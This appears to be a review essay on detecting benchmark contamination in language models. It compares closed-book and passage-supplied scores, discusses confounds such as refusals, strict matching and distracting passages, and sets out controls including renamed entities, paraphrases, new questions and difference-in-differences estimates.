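Finding out which questions a model can already answer is a good reason to run the closed-book test, and several of these papers use it this way. Li and colleagues removed questions that GPT-4o could answer unaided so they could compare two ways of supplying documents. *Hidden Commitment* (2026), a study of how models choose between conflicting answers, ran 1,386 questions closed-book, and the model answered 175 correctly. The researchers could then check whether a result held for the 1,131 questions on which the model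 gave neither of the conflicting answers. They describe the closed-book test as "a recall proxy, not proof of absent knowledge".

The test is imperfect even for this purpose. Li and colleagues' filter kept all 3,687 questions in two multiple-choice datasets, although guessing alone should have produced many correct answers. The closed-book score also doesn't show how much memory contributes once a model can search. In *LiveBrowseComp*, six models averaged 26.1% without tools, but 6.2% with a search tool when the researchers had removed every document supporting the answers. Unhelpful search results apparently led the models away from answers they could otherwise have given, so subtracting the closed-book score from the score with search doesn't isolate what searching added.

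A correct closed-book answer shows that a question is answerable without context, but not that it was in the pretraining data. Whether a question is answerable depends on the model and on how researchers ask and grade it, while whether it leaked depends on the training data. A model can answer a question that never leaked, or fail to remember the answer to one that did. LastingBench calls any correct closed-book answer "knowledge leakage", so the term doesn't distinguish leaked questions from those the model can answer for other reasons.

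If a model memorised TriviaQA's test questions, its score overstates its knowledge of trivia, but if it learned the same facts from other pretraining text, the score is a fair measure. Removing the questions it can answer would then defeat the purpose of the test. Researchers could repair a leaked test of knowledge by writing new questions about the same facts, but a test of searching needs questions about facts the model hasn't learned.

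## When do a low closed-book score and a large gap hide exposure?

A model can do badly on a closed-book test even when it trained on the source material. The facts may have appeared too rarely in the training data for it to learn them, or the model may be too small to store them. A closed-book test also detects only memories strong enough to produce an answer from the question alone. A weaker memory may have no visible effect until the prompt includes the passage, which the memory could then help the model use. Exposure would then raise the context-supplied score more than the closed-book score, and the larger gap would make the dataset look less like training data.

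### Exposure that helps only once the passage is supplied

Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) raised this objection in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, which introduced NoCha, a benchmark about novels. Readers wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about books they had read, one true and one false. A model gets the whole book and scores a point only if it judges both claims correctly, so random guessing gives 25%. Earlier benchmarks had used novels that are freely available online. One of them, NovelQA, included a closed-book test to check that training data wasn't affecting the results.

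Karpinska and colleagues argued that a low closed-book score can't rule out that a model was trained on the book. The model may retain the text imperfectly, and that can still affect its output. It may then fail without the book but do better with the book in the prompt than it would with an unfamiliar one. For example, it might not retain a minor scene well enough to answer a question about it, but still retain the characters and plot, which would make the scene easier to interpret.

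*One Thousand and One Pairs* didn't test this directly. It mostly avoided the problem by using 63 books published in 2023 or 2024, but it also included four classics that the models had almost certainly trained on. The only classic short enough for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo was *The Great Gatsby*. With the novel in the prompt, GPT-4o correctly judged 73.3% of its pairs of true and false claims, compared with 55.8% across all the books it could process. GPT-4 Turbo correctly judged 66.7%, compared with 40.2% overall.

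This fits the objection, but there were only 15 pairs about *Gatsby*. A model with GPT-4o's overall accuracy would do at least that well by luck about one time in eight, and one with GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy about one time in thirty. The novel is also half as long as the average book in NoCha, and its claims may have been easier. Karpinska and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from the *Gatsby* result.

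An earlier paper, *Data Contamination* (2022), describes an experiment that separates remembering test material from benefiting from it. The researchers added only half of a labelled test set to a model's pretraining data. After pretraining, they measured how much better the model filled in missing words in the half it had seen than in the half it hadn't. They then fine-tuned the model on the task and measured how much better it performed on the half it had seen. A closed-book score is closer to the first measurement, but Karpinska and colleagues were worried about the second.

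### Passages that drift away from the training text

The closest thing to an empirical test is Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*. They tested whether models answer questions about a passage better when it resembles text they trained on. They searched Wikipedia's edit history for other versions of the paragraphs used in six Wikipedia-based benchmarks. For SQuAD 1.1, they found 1,531 edited versions of 825 paragraphs. When a benchmark's answers were quotations from the passage, they kept only versions that still contained an answer.

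They then tested eight open models with public training data in three steps:

1. **Closed-book filter.** Each model attempted the questions without a passage, and the researchers dropped those it answered correctly.
2. **Similarity.** They found Wikipedia text in the model's training data with the same article title as the edited passage. They compared the two with an embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and recorded the highest similarity.
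3. **Reading.** The model answered the remaining questions with the edited passage in the prompt. The researchers sorted the results into ten bins by similarity and calculated the accuracy in each.

Accuracy generally fell as the passages became less similar to the training text. In one of the steeper declines, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 answered 71.1% of questions correctly on BoolQ, a yes/no benchmark, when similarity was between 0.9 and 1.0, but only 12.5% when it was between 0.1 and 0.2. Across the OLMo models and all six benchmarks, accuracy fell by an average of about 6.6 percentage points for each 0.1 drop in similarity, but the size of the fall varied widely. On HotpotQA, the average was only about 2.4 points.

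A score of 12.5% is well below the 50% or so that guessing should give on yes/no questions. The closed-book filter probably explains this. It left only questions that the model had got wrong or declined to answer without a passage, so a model that repeated its earlier responses would score zero. OLMo 2 may often have repeated them when given unfamiliar versions of the passage.

The filter also shows how the OLMo models did closed-book. The table gives the range across four of them.

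| Benchmark | Closed-book accuracy | Ways to score without knowing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2.4–5.8% | Few |
| AdversarialQA | 2.1–12.5% | Few |
| HotpotQA | 2.8–9.3% | Few |
| WikiWhy | 0–3.4% | Few |
| BoolQ | 36.4–61.4% | Guessing true or false |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 52.1–56.5% | Replying "unanswerable" |

The closed-book scores on SQuAD 2.0 probably reflect the scoring rather than exposure. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that the paragraph doesn't answer, for which the correct reply is "unanswerable". The closed-book prompt offered that reply, so a model could score well by giving it to every question. Wu and colleagues don't report separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions, but the same models scored under 6% on SQuAD 1.1, where every question has an answer.

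All the models had trained on Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD 1.1's passages, though those SQuAD scores alone might suggest they hadn't. They generally did better when the passage resembled what they had read there, as expected from Karpinska and colleagues' argument. Gu and colleagues found something similar for facts. Even when the prompt contained SQuAD's paragraph, nanochat did better on questions whose answers were in its training data.

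Similarity to the training text may not be the whole cause, however. The benchmarks' writers based their questions on the original paragraphs. A heavily edited version may still contain the answer but match the question less well, which would make it harder for a model to use regardless of its training data. To check this, Wu and colleagues had people answer questions from each similarity bin on four of the benchmarks. Human accuracy didn't consistently fall, so the edited passages were still answerable. But the annotators were doctoral students, and a looser match between question and passage could reduce a small model's accuracy more than theirs. A comparison with a model that had never trained on Wikipedia would settle the matter, but the study doesn't include one.

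The closed-book filter may also have missed many questions that the models could answer. The prompt offered "unanswerable" as a reply, and on SQuAD 1.1 every such reply counted as a failure. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, an ordinary three-billion-parameter model answered 39.7% of SQuAD questions closed-book, far more than the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 did here. The questions and scoring may have differed, but refusals could well account for much of the difference. If so, some of the memory that helped the models read familiar passages was ordinary recall that the closed-book test missed.

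### Unclear questions, refusals and strict matching

Some questions are too unclear to answer without their passage. Shaier and colleagues' annotators checked 100 SQuAD questions, and if those are representative, even a model that had learned every fact in Wikipedia would score only about 69% closed-book, plus lucky guesses. A model that had memorised SQuAD's questions and answers could score higher, so correct answers to unclear questions would be unusually good evidence of item exposure.

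Conversational benchmarks have more of these questions. A model can't answer "Did she win?" without the earlier turns, which usually name the person and the contest. Alushi and colleagues included those turns in their closed-book runs. Leaving them out would have lowered the scores without changing what the models had learned. Including them can inflate the scores, because earlier answers may contain information from the passage.

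Models also decline to answer questions they could get right. This may have happened often in Alushi and colleagues' closed-book runs, if the prompts told the model to use only the supplied context. On DoQA, which draws on Stack Exchange forums about cooking, travel and films, the model also sometimes refused by saying it couldn't give legal advice or discuss violence or weapons. Refusals of this second kind can lower both scores, so they don't necessarily widen the gap.

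Strict word matching can inflate the gap, but it can also lower both scores so far that the gap disappears, as it did for Llama 2 13B on the university admissions questions.

### What makes up the gap

Supplying a passage has two effects. It lets the model answer some questions it had got wrong, and it causes the model to miss some it had got right. The context gain is the difference between them:

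G = (1 − A_closed) × r − A_closed × (1 − s)

Here r is the share of questions the model gets wrong closed-book that it answers correctly with the passage, and s is the share of questions it gets right closed-book that it still answers correctly with the passage. Shaier and colleagues reported these shares for several models, using strict exact match. The gains below are calculated from their results.

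| Model and benchmark | Closed-book | Successes kept (s) | Failures fixed (r) | With passage | Context gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, SQuAD | 0.9% | 82.0% | 78.4% | 78.4% | 77.5 points |
| GPT-4, SQuAD | 8.7% | 45.3% | 10.4% | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
| GPT-4, AdversarialQA | 5.9% | 58.4% | 4.8% | 8.0% | 2.1 points |
| T5-Large, Natural Questions | 18.2% | 85.9% | 21.0% | 32.9% | 14.7 points |

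GPT-4's small gain of 4.7 points on SQuAD is weak evidence that it had memorised the benchmark, because its score with the passage was only 13.4%. The far smaller T5-Base scored 78.4% with the passage, though it is unlikely to be the better reader. Shaier and colleagues had fine-tuned T5-Base on SQuAD, which taught it to give short answers in the benchmark's style. They gave GPT-4 the question and the passage without asking for a short answer, so it probably gave many correct answers that failed an exact match. With the passage, GPT-4 was also marked wrong on more than half of the questions it had got right without it, perhaps because it then wrote longer answers.

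The formula also shows how a large gap can hide exposure. Suppose a model that never saw a set of passages scores 2% closed-book and can answer 60% of the remaining questions with the passages. If it keeps all its closed-book successes, it gains 58.8 points. Now suppose exposure would have raised its closed-book score to 8% and let it answer 70% of the remaining questions with the passages. It would then gain 64.4 points. Exposure would raise both scores and widen the gap, so it would be wrong to treat the large gap as a sign of unfamiliar material.

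### Low scores even with the right passage

A gap can be small because the model scores badly even with the gold context. In Alushi and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B reached an F1 of 83.9 with gold context on CoQA but stayed below 40 on four of the other seven datasets. The gap on those four could not be large, however little the model had memorized.

The form of the answers explains some of the difference. CoQA's reference answers average about 4 tokens, while INSCIT's average 45. Two people who agreed on the content of a 45-token answer would rarely word it the same way. Many of Doc2Dial's reference answers are follow-up questions about a person's case, and the right passage doesn't show which question is the reference answer. DoQA's forum answers draw on the writers' personal knowledge, so the passage may not contain everything in the reference.

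A low score with context doesn't always mean a small gap. da Silva and Eicher note that a model may read a language poorly and still gain a lot from a passage in it. A model that scores 3% closed-book and 35% with the passage gains 32 points but still fails most of the questions.

### Passages that distract

Extra text can also lower the context-supplied score. *RAGGED* (Hsia, Shaikh et al., 2024) compared models' closed-book F1 scores with their scores when given 1 to 50 retrieved passages, using Natural Questions, HotpotQA and the biomedical dataset BioASQ. Claude Haiku consistently did worse with passages than without them. The Llama models benefited from a few passages but not from many. Google's Flan models had low closed-book scores and did better with passages.

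Memorisation could contribute to these differences, since the models trained on different data, but the results with gold passages point to another cause. On BioASQ, Claude Haiku and Llama 3 70B scored below their closed-book results even when they were given only the gold passages. Hsia and colleagues found that both models tended to produce gibberish as the number of passages grew. This negative gap is a failure to handle the prompt, and would be a poor reason to suspect that BioASQ was in the training data.

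The ten-token output limit that Hsia and colleagues set may have contributed too. If a model began by restating the question, the limit could cut it off before it answered.

Karpinska and colleagues tested models on claims about short stories, giving each model either the relevant story or the whole collection that contained it. Both prompts included the evidence, but Claude 3 Opus's accuracy was as much as 44.5 percentage points lower with the whole collection. The size of a context gain therefore depends on how much other material comes with the gold passage.

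### Memory that overrides the passage

A model may also ignore the passage and answer from memory. This lowers the context-supplied score only when the memory is wrong or out of date. The model then gets the question wrong both with and without the passage, and the gap shrinks. The wrong answer may itself come from exposure, for instance to an older version of the same Wikipedia article, and that exposure could then cause both the low closed-book score and the small gap.

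Shaier and colleagues tested for this by replacing the answer in each passage with a different one. On Natural Questions items it already knew, T5-Large matched the reference 85.9% of the time with the original passage, but gave the new answer only 10.5% of the time with an altered one. This is an extreme case, because earlier researchers had fine-tuned that model to answer without passages. Shaier and colleagues also fine-tuned six models themselves and tested them on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. These models gave the altered answer to between 63% and 75% of the questions they knew. The rate was slightly higher on questions they didn't know, as one would expect if memory sometimes overrides the text.

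Telling a model to use only the passage may not prevent this. Da Silva and Eicher point out that the instruction reduces open reliance on outside knowledge but can't guarantee that an answer came from the passage.

Context can worsen a model's predictions on text it has memorised word for word. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) gives examples from Pythia-410M, a small model with public training data. Adding context mostly worsened the model's next-token predictions on medical abstracts it had trained on, but mostly improved them on BBC news articles from 2025, which it could not have seen. In these examples, a negative effect of context accompanies exposure, but the two kinds of text are very different, and predicting the next token of a document is not the same as answering a question about it.

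Exposure can therefore shrink the gap, either by letting the model answer without the passage or by making it rely on what it learned in pretraining instead of the passage. It can also widen the gap by making the passage easier for the model to read.

### Three pairs of scores

Three invented pairs of scores show how misleading the gap can be by itself.

| Closed-book | Context-supplied | Context gain |
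|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 34 points |
| 2% | 80% | 78 points |
| 15% | 20% | 5 points |

The model that goes from 15% closed-book to 20% with context has a small gap, but this reveals almost nothing about its training data. It fails four questions in five even with the answer in front of it, most likely because of poor reading, distracting passages, refusals or strict scoring, and the same problems may have lowered its closed-book score. A 5-point gap would mean something quite different if both scores were high, as they were when models answered TriviaQA almost as well without its documents.

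The model that goes from 50% to 84% has a fairly large gap, but it already answers half the questions correctly from memory or by guessing. Its closed-book score deserves more attention than its gap. That score is more suspicious when the facts are less widely known. If they come from obscure documents, the 34-point gain would do little to weaken the evidence of exposure.

The model that goes from 2% closed-book to 80% with the passages supplied may have trained on those passages, even though it looks the least exposed. It recalls almost none of the answers without them, so it probably hasn't memorised the benchmark's questions and answers in a form it can reproduce. But the two scores can't show whether it would also score 80% on passages it had never seen, which someone using the benchmark to compare reading ability would need to know.

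## Which added controls make the comparison better evidence?

Two scores on one benchmark can't show what the model would have scored if it had never seen the material. Researchers have tried to estimate that score by replacing names in the questions, rewording the questions, writing new ones, using datasets published after the model's training data was collected, or subtracting a comparable model's score. Each control rules out some rival explanations but not others, and most can also change how hard the questions are.

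### Replacing real names with invented ones

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, present SeedRG, which turns an existing benchmark into a new one about invented people, places and works. They wanted to test retrieval systems on questions that models can't answer from memory. By their measures, a good benchmark has low "leakage error" (the closed-book score) and high "answerability accuracy" (the context gain).

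GPT-4o-mini produces the new items in four steps:

1. It extracts a "reasoning graph" from the question and passages, which maps the people and things mentioned and the links that lead to the answer.
2. It replaces each name with an invented one of the same type, in the question, the answer and the passages. A question about the nationality of the Hurlingham Reggae Band's lead singer (Italian-Scottish) becomes one about the lead singer of Mellow Vibes Harmony (Galician-Welsh).
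3. It extracts the graph again and discards the item if the structure has changed.
4. It attempts the new question three times without the passages and discards the item if any response contains the right answer.

Liu and colleagues applied this to three models, using 74 questions from HotpotQA, 100 from QASC (a set of multiple-choice science questions) and 70 from a Wikipedia-based set that they label WikiHop. Each cell below gives the result on the original questions, then on the new ones.

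| Model and dataset | Closed-book | Gold context | Context gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, HotpotQA | 50.0% → 1.4% | 83.8% → 43.2% | 33.8 → 41.8 |
| GPT-5, WikiHop | 62.9% → 11.4% | 82.9% → 57.1% | 20.0 → 45.7 |
| GPT-5, QASC | 75.0% → 14.0% | 93.0% → 85.0% | 18.0 → 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HotpotQA | 45.9% → 13.5% | 93.2% → 73.0% | 47.3 → 59.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, WikiHop | 38.6% → 12.9% | 92.9% → 78.6% | 54.3 → 65.7 |
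| Claude Sonnet 4.5, QASC | 82.0% → 17.0% | 99.0% → 86.0% | 17.0 → 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, HotpotQA | 31.1% → 4.1% | 81.1% → 51.4% | 50.0 → 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, WikiHop | 40.0% → 5.7% | 81.4% → 57.1% | 41.4 → 51.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, QASC | 77.0% → 16.0% | 98.0% → 92.0% | 21.0 → 76.0 |

The new questions have the same form as the old ones, so GPT-5 is unlikely to have answered half of HotpotQA correctly from clues in the wording. But the low closed-book scores on the new questions are partly due to the last step, which discards questions that a model can guess. The comparison also can't distinguish a model that memorised HotpotQA from one that learned the same facts from Wikipedia, because neither would have learned anything about Mellow Vibes Harmony.

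The scores with gold context also fell, by 41 points for GPT-5 on HotpotQA. Perhaps memory had propped up the old score, but direct recall can explain only part of the fall. GPT-5 answered 50.0% of the original questions closed-book. Even if it kept all of those when it had the passages, it must have answered 67.6% of the others to reach 83.8%:

0.500 + 0.500 × 0.676 = 0.838

If the new questions were as easy as the ones GPT-5 couldn't answer from memory, it should have scored about 68% on them with the passages, but it scored 43%, which leaves about 25 points unexplained. The same calculation leaves 14 points unexplained for Claude and 21 for Gemini.

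Some of the remainder could come from a vaguer familiarity with the real names, which might help a model follow a passage even when it can't recall the answer. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect more carefully. It used 1,200 questions about 100 Wikipedia introductions, with ten versions of each containing invented names, numbers and dates. With the text in the prompt, nine models' accuracy fell by only 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 95.7% to 92.3%. When models got the altered reasoning questions wrong, they gave the original answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time.

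HotpotQA requires combining several documents, so familiarity may help more there. But harder or faulty items probably caused much of the fall in Liu and colleagues' results. In *MemoReason*, people checked every item and corrected almost half of the questions and answers that an AI model had drafted. SeedRG relies instead on automatic checks by a weaker model. Faulty items can't explain the whole fall, though, because Claude answered 73% of the new HotpotQA questions correctly. It is unclear why GPT-5 did so much worse on them.

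In some cases, the context gain alone would not have shown these changes. For example, Gemini's gain on HotpotQA barely moved, although both scores used to calculate it fell by more than 25 points.

Liu and colleagues also report that the new questions separate retrieval systems that had looked alike. With GPT-5 writing the answers, four systems scored between 83.8% and 86.5% on the original HotpotQA, but between 29.7% and 47.3% on the new version. We would expect this if GPT-5 had been answering from memory regardless of what the systems found. On WikiHop, however, the gap between the best and worst systems narrowed from 19 points to 10. The samples are also small, so the best system's 4-point lead over the gold passages on the new HotpotQA amounts to three questions.

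### Rewording the questions

Rewording a question keeps the facts and changes only the text a model could have memorised, as in LastingBench's rephrased questions. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this with 100 questions from six MMLU subjects. The questions come without passages, so all the scores are closed-book. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each question and an "indirect" version that describes the key names without stating them.

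| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

Reddy M and Karmakar attribute the drops to models relying on familiar wording. That may be right for Llama and Qwen, which lost about 14 points in both conditions. But the indirect versions are harder for anyone, because the reader must first work out what the question refers to. GPT-4o's score rose by 9 points on paraphrases it had written itself, which suggests that the source of the paraphrases affects scores.

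The figures also have problems. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, probably because of a fault in how the researchers ran the model or read its answers. The study reports no confidence intervals. The average drop on the indirect versions is 11.5 points in the breakdown by subject but 7.0 in the breakdown by model, although both should cover the same answers. The largest drops, 19.8 points in law and in ethics, each amount to three or four questions out of about 17.

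A paraphrase can accidentally change a question's meaning, a risk that *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) acknowledges in its own results. Strict checking reduces this risk but leaves fewer questions to test. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) accepted a paraphrase only if it kept the answer's wording, differed enough from the original, and was rated by two models as having the same meaning. Only 138 of 200 questions had a paraphrase that passed. Even a faithful paraphrase can change a model's answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) argues that this sensitivity to wording can look like contamination.

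Giving the same reworded questions to a model that never saw the originals shows whether the rewording changed their difficulty. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports such a test for models that read images as well as text. On altered versions of one benchmark's questions, a clean model scored 7.8 points higher than on the originals, while two copies trained on the benchmark scored 9.0 and 23.1 points lower. The altered questions were easier, so the copies' results alone would have understated the effect of training on the benchmark.

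The bias can also go the other way. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found that clean models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases of HellaSwag, as large a drop as in deliberately contaminated models. They therefore subtracted the clean model's drop from the tested model's. Across four benchmarks, the remaining drop averaged 18.7 points for models fine-tuned on the test questions and was about zero for models trained only on the benchmarks' official training questions.

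A drop that remains after this subtraction is good evidence of item exposure, because training on an encyclopedia wouldn't make a model better at one particular wording of a question. The absence of a drop is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen the items. Models that had trained on the paraphrases passed Xiao and Cheng's test, and only newly written questions revealed that training.

### Writing new questions

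Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, made an early attempt to build a statistical test on comparisons of this kind. They compared a model's score on a benchmark with its score on a reference benchmark, which could be a reworded version, a set of new questions of the same kind, or a different benchmark for the same skill. A model that does worse on the reference may simply have found it harder. To correct for this, they ran about 20 other models on both benchmarks. They paired the lowest score on one with the lowest on the other, then the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on, and fitted a smooth curve through the pairs. The curve, H, converts a score on the reference into an expected score on the original. The estimated effect is:

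δ = actual score on the original − H(score on the reference)

In their example, a model scores 60% on the reference, which the curve converts to an expected 37% on the original. It actually scores 72%, so δ is 35 points. They repeated the calculation on random resamples of the models and the questions to see how easily chance could produce such a result.

Dekoninck and colleagues checked the method by fine-tuning models on half of each benchmark and comparing scores on the two halves to measure the true effect of contamination. Their estimates followed the true effect closely (r² = 0.94). With new questions as the reference, the test detected 98% of the contaminated models.

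The curve corrects for a reference that is harder for every model, but not for one that is harder only for a particular kind of model. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 36 points above expectation on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when the reference was a multiple-choice maths benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues doubted that this was memorisation, because Phi-2's training had focused on reasoning and it could write out its working on GSM8K but not on the reference. The test also measures inflation only relative to the other models, so it misses contamination that they all share.

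Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination as a score that doesn't carry over to similar questions, whatever the cause. Choosing the best of thousands of models by their benchmark scores can produce such a score even if no test question was in the training data. Researchers who get a positive result therefore still need to check the training data before concluding that it included the benchmark.

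For a benchmark with passages, the most useful new questions are about the same passages. A model that read the passages in training has the same advantage on the old and new questions, so a higher score on the old ones points to item exposure. New questions about new passages, as in RepLiQA's later releases, can't separate item exposure from passage exposure. New questions also can't show that a model is reasoning instead of remembering. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that in subjects such as law and clinical genomics, public documents usually contain the answer before anyone writes the question.

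### Comparing datasets from before and after the cutoff

A dataset published after a model's training data were collected can't be in those data, so its release date provides a control that requires no new questions. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) tested 12 models on datasets released before and after each model's training data were collected. They counted how often a model beat the "majority baseline", the accuracy of always giving the most common label. Models beat it significantly more often on the older datasets, and rarely by a significant margin on the newer ones. Li and Flanigan were looking for any training examples of the task, not only copies of the test questions.

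Newer datasets may simply be harder, since researchers tend to replace tests that models have mastered. Li and Flanigan removed some tasks known to be difficult, then checked the rest with models that had been fine-tuned on each one. Those models' accuracy had almost no relationship with the datasets' release dates (R² = 0.001). This check only partly rules out difficulty as an explanation, because fine-tuning teaches a model what a task requires. A new and unusual task could be easy after fine-tuning and still be hard to understand from a prompt.

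One OpenAI model did better than its predecessor on datasets from before 2021 but worse on later ones. This is stronger evidence, because a general improvement should have raised both scores. However, there were few datasets. For the first LLaMA model, 13 were older than the training data and only three were newer.

A dataset with a late release date can still be contaminated. Li and Flanigan suspected that OpenAI's models had learned one of the newer datasets because the dataset's creators had tested those models on it before publishing it. They describe the date comparison as having high recall but low precision, meaning it catches most contamination but also raises many false alarms.

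Xiao and Cheng found the method unusable on two other collections of results. In one, nine of the 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to serve as a clean comparison. In the other, the only clean models were old and weak, and the estimated effect on GSM8K was positive or negative depending on how they weighted the questions.

A small difference between periods can also be misleading. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 succeeded on 74.4% of forecasts for periods its training data might have covered and 72.8% for later ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −5.3 to 8.5 points. The researchers warn that this interval doesn't limit the size of any contamination effect, because the earlier topics may have been harder to predict, which would have hidden the effect.

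### Subtracting a comparable model's score

Researchers who study vision-language models, which take images as well as text, have a similar problem to the one with passages. A model may answer a question about an image without seeing the image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), which introduced a benchmark called MMStar, proposes two measures:

multi-modal gain = score with images − score without images

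multi-modal leakage = score without images − score of the text-only base model, or zero if that is negative

The gain corresponds to the context gain. The leakage measure adds a control that most closed-book studies lack. Developers build a vision-language model by training a text-only model further on images and text, so testing the text-only model shows what the system could answer before that training.

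For example, Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8% on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, when it had the images, and 43.6% without them. Its text-only base, Mixtral 8x7B, scored 25.7%. The images therefore added only 1.2 points (the gain), while the model without images scored 17.9 points higher than its base (the leakage). The paper takes leakage like this as a sign that training on images and text had included the test questions.

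But the base model scored low partly because it declined to answer or used the wrong format. When the prompt included two worked examples, it scored 35.1%, which would reduce the leakage to 8.5 points. The further training may also have taught the model ordinary facts, or how to answer multiple-choice questions. Setting negative results to zero also biases averages upwards, because it removes chance errors that push a result below zero but keeps those that push it up.

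For text, the equivalent is to compare closed-book scores from just before and just after a training stage:

text leakage = closed-book score after the stage − closed-book score before it

This could work for midtraining or instruction tuning if the developer has published a version of the model from before that stage. It can't work for pretraining as a whole, because a model has learned nothing before pretraining. The ideal baseline for pretraining is a second model trained on the same data without the benchmark, as in Wei and colleagues' experiments with planted questions. Otherwise researchers have to use existing models of similar ability whose training data they can search. Such models may still have learned more or less than the tested model for reasons unrelated to the benchmark, so the comparison also needs questions that were in neither model's training data.

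### A protocol

These controls compensate for some of one another's weaknesses. A researcher who suspects that a model was trained on a benchmark's questions could combine them as follows.

1. Use identical prompts and grading for every model and both conditions, apart from the passage. The closed-book prompt should not tell the model to rely on supplied text. Count refusals separately, and have people check a sample of the grades.
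2. Report both the closed-book and the gold-context score, with confidence intervals. With 74 questions, a score of 50% has a 95% interval of about 11 points either way. If several questions share a passage, resample whole passages when calculating the interval, as Tighidet and colleagues did with documents, because the answers aren't independent.
3. Estimate how many answers the questions give away. One way is to train a small model with little factual knowledge on some of the benchmark's questions without their passages, then test it on the rest. For multiple-choice benchmarks, also test models on the options alone.
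4. Build a matched unseen set. Have people write new questions about the same passages, following the original instructions, and keep them unpublished until the test is over. Don't remove the questions that models can answer closed-book unless you do the same to the original set.
5. Run several comparison models of similar ability, preferably ones whose training data you have searched for the benchmark. If their abilities differ widely, fit a curve as in *ConStat*.
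6. Calculate a difference-in-differences. Subtract the tested model's score on the new questions from its score on the public ones, then subtract the same difference for the comparison models.

Suppose the public and unseen sets have 1,000 questions each, and the researcher has five comparison models. All the numbers below are invented.

| Model and condition | Public questions | New questions | Difference |
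|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model, closed-book | 46% | 31% | 15 points |
| Comparison average, closed-book | 34% | 30% | 4 points |
| Tested model, gold context | 82% | 78% | 4 points |
| Comparison average, gold context | 77% | 74% | 3 points |

For the closed-book scores, the estimate is:

(46 − 31) − (34 − 30) = 11 points

The comparison models also did better on the public questions, by 4 points on average, so those questions were probably a little easier. Subtracting those 4 points from the tested model's 15 leaves 11. If we treat the four closed-book scores as independent and calculate the error as if the comparison average came from a single model, the 95% interval for that remainder is roughly 5 to 17 points. With only 100 questions in each set, it would run from about −8 to 30, and the result would mean little. The researcher should also look at each comparison model separately. The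 tested model's 15 points stand out if the other models' differences range from 1 to 7, but not if one of them also reaches 15.

The same calculation works for the context gain. The tested model gains 36 points on the public questions and 47 on the new ones, while the comparison models gain 43 and 44:

(36 − 47) − (43 − 44) = −10 points

The tested model therefore gains 10 points less on the public questions than would be expected from the other results. A 36-point gain wouldn't have looked suspicious by itself.

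Both sets use the same passages, so having read those passages can't easily explain the 11 points. General knowledge could explain them only if the public questions ask about better-known facts and the tested model benefits from this more than the comparison models do. The model most likely trained on the questions or close copies of them, though the estimate doesn't show whether this happened in pretraining or later. An estimate near zero would not rule out training on the questions, because the model could have seen them too few times, or too early in training, for them to affect its answers.

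## How do other methods of detecting contamination compare?

To compare closed-book and context-supplied scores, a researcher needs only a benchmark and a model that answers questions. Other methods examine the training data, the probabilities that a model gives to a text, or its ability to reproduce or recognise a benchmark's wording. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) reviews 50 papers on these methods and identifies eight assumptions behind them. Six can fail under some conditions, and the other two are hard to evaluate because of what they require. One of those two is that if a model has seen an example, it can fill in the example's key information from the rest. A closed-book test for contamination relies on a very similar assumption, with the answer as the missing information.

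### Searching the training data

The most direct method is to search the training data for the benchmark. A program can look for exact copies, long runs of shared words (as GPT-3's developers did) or near matches. Another language model can check whether two passages have the same meaning. Searching for the benchmark's questions and answers tests for item exposure, and searching for its passages tests for source exposure. Gu and colleagues searched nanochat's data for facts.

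The main obstacle is access to the training data. Fu and colleagues checked the top ten models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 and found that no developer had disclosed this data. Outsiders therefore depend on the developers' own searches, which can be crude. According to Golchin and Surdeanu's *Data Contamination Quiz*, OpenAI checked GPT-4 by looking for matches between 50-character pieces of text, using at most 1,000 examples from each benchmark. It reported contamination of about 25% for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 21% for DROP. A search like this misses reworded questions, and it can flag a question that merely shares a common phrase with a web page.

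A match also shows only that the text was in the data, not that it raised the model's score.

### Measuring how predictable the text is

Some models return the probability of each token in a text. Training on a text raises these probabilities, so a researcher can check whether a benchmark's text has an unusually low loss, which is the average of −log(probability) over its tokens. But simple or formulaic text also has a low loss, even if the model wasn't trained on it.

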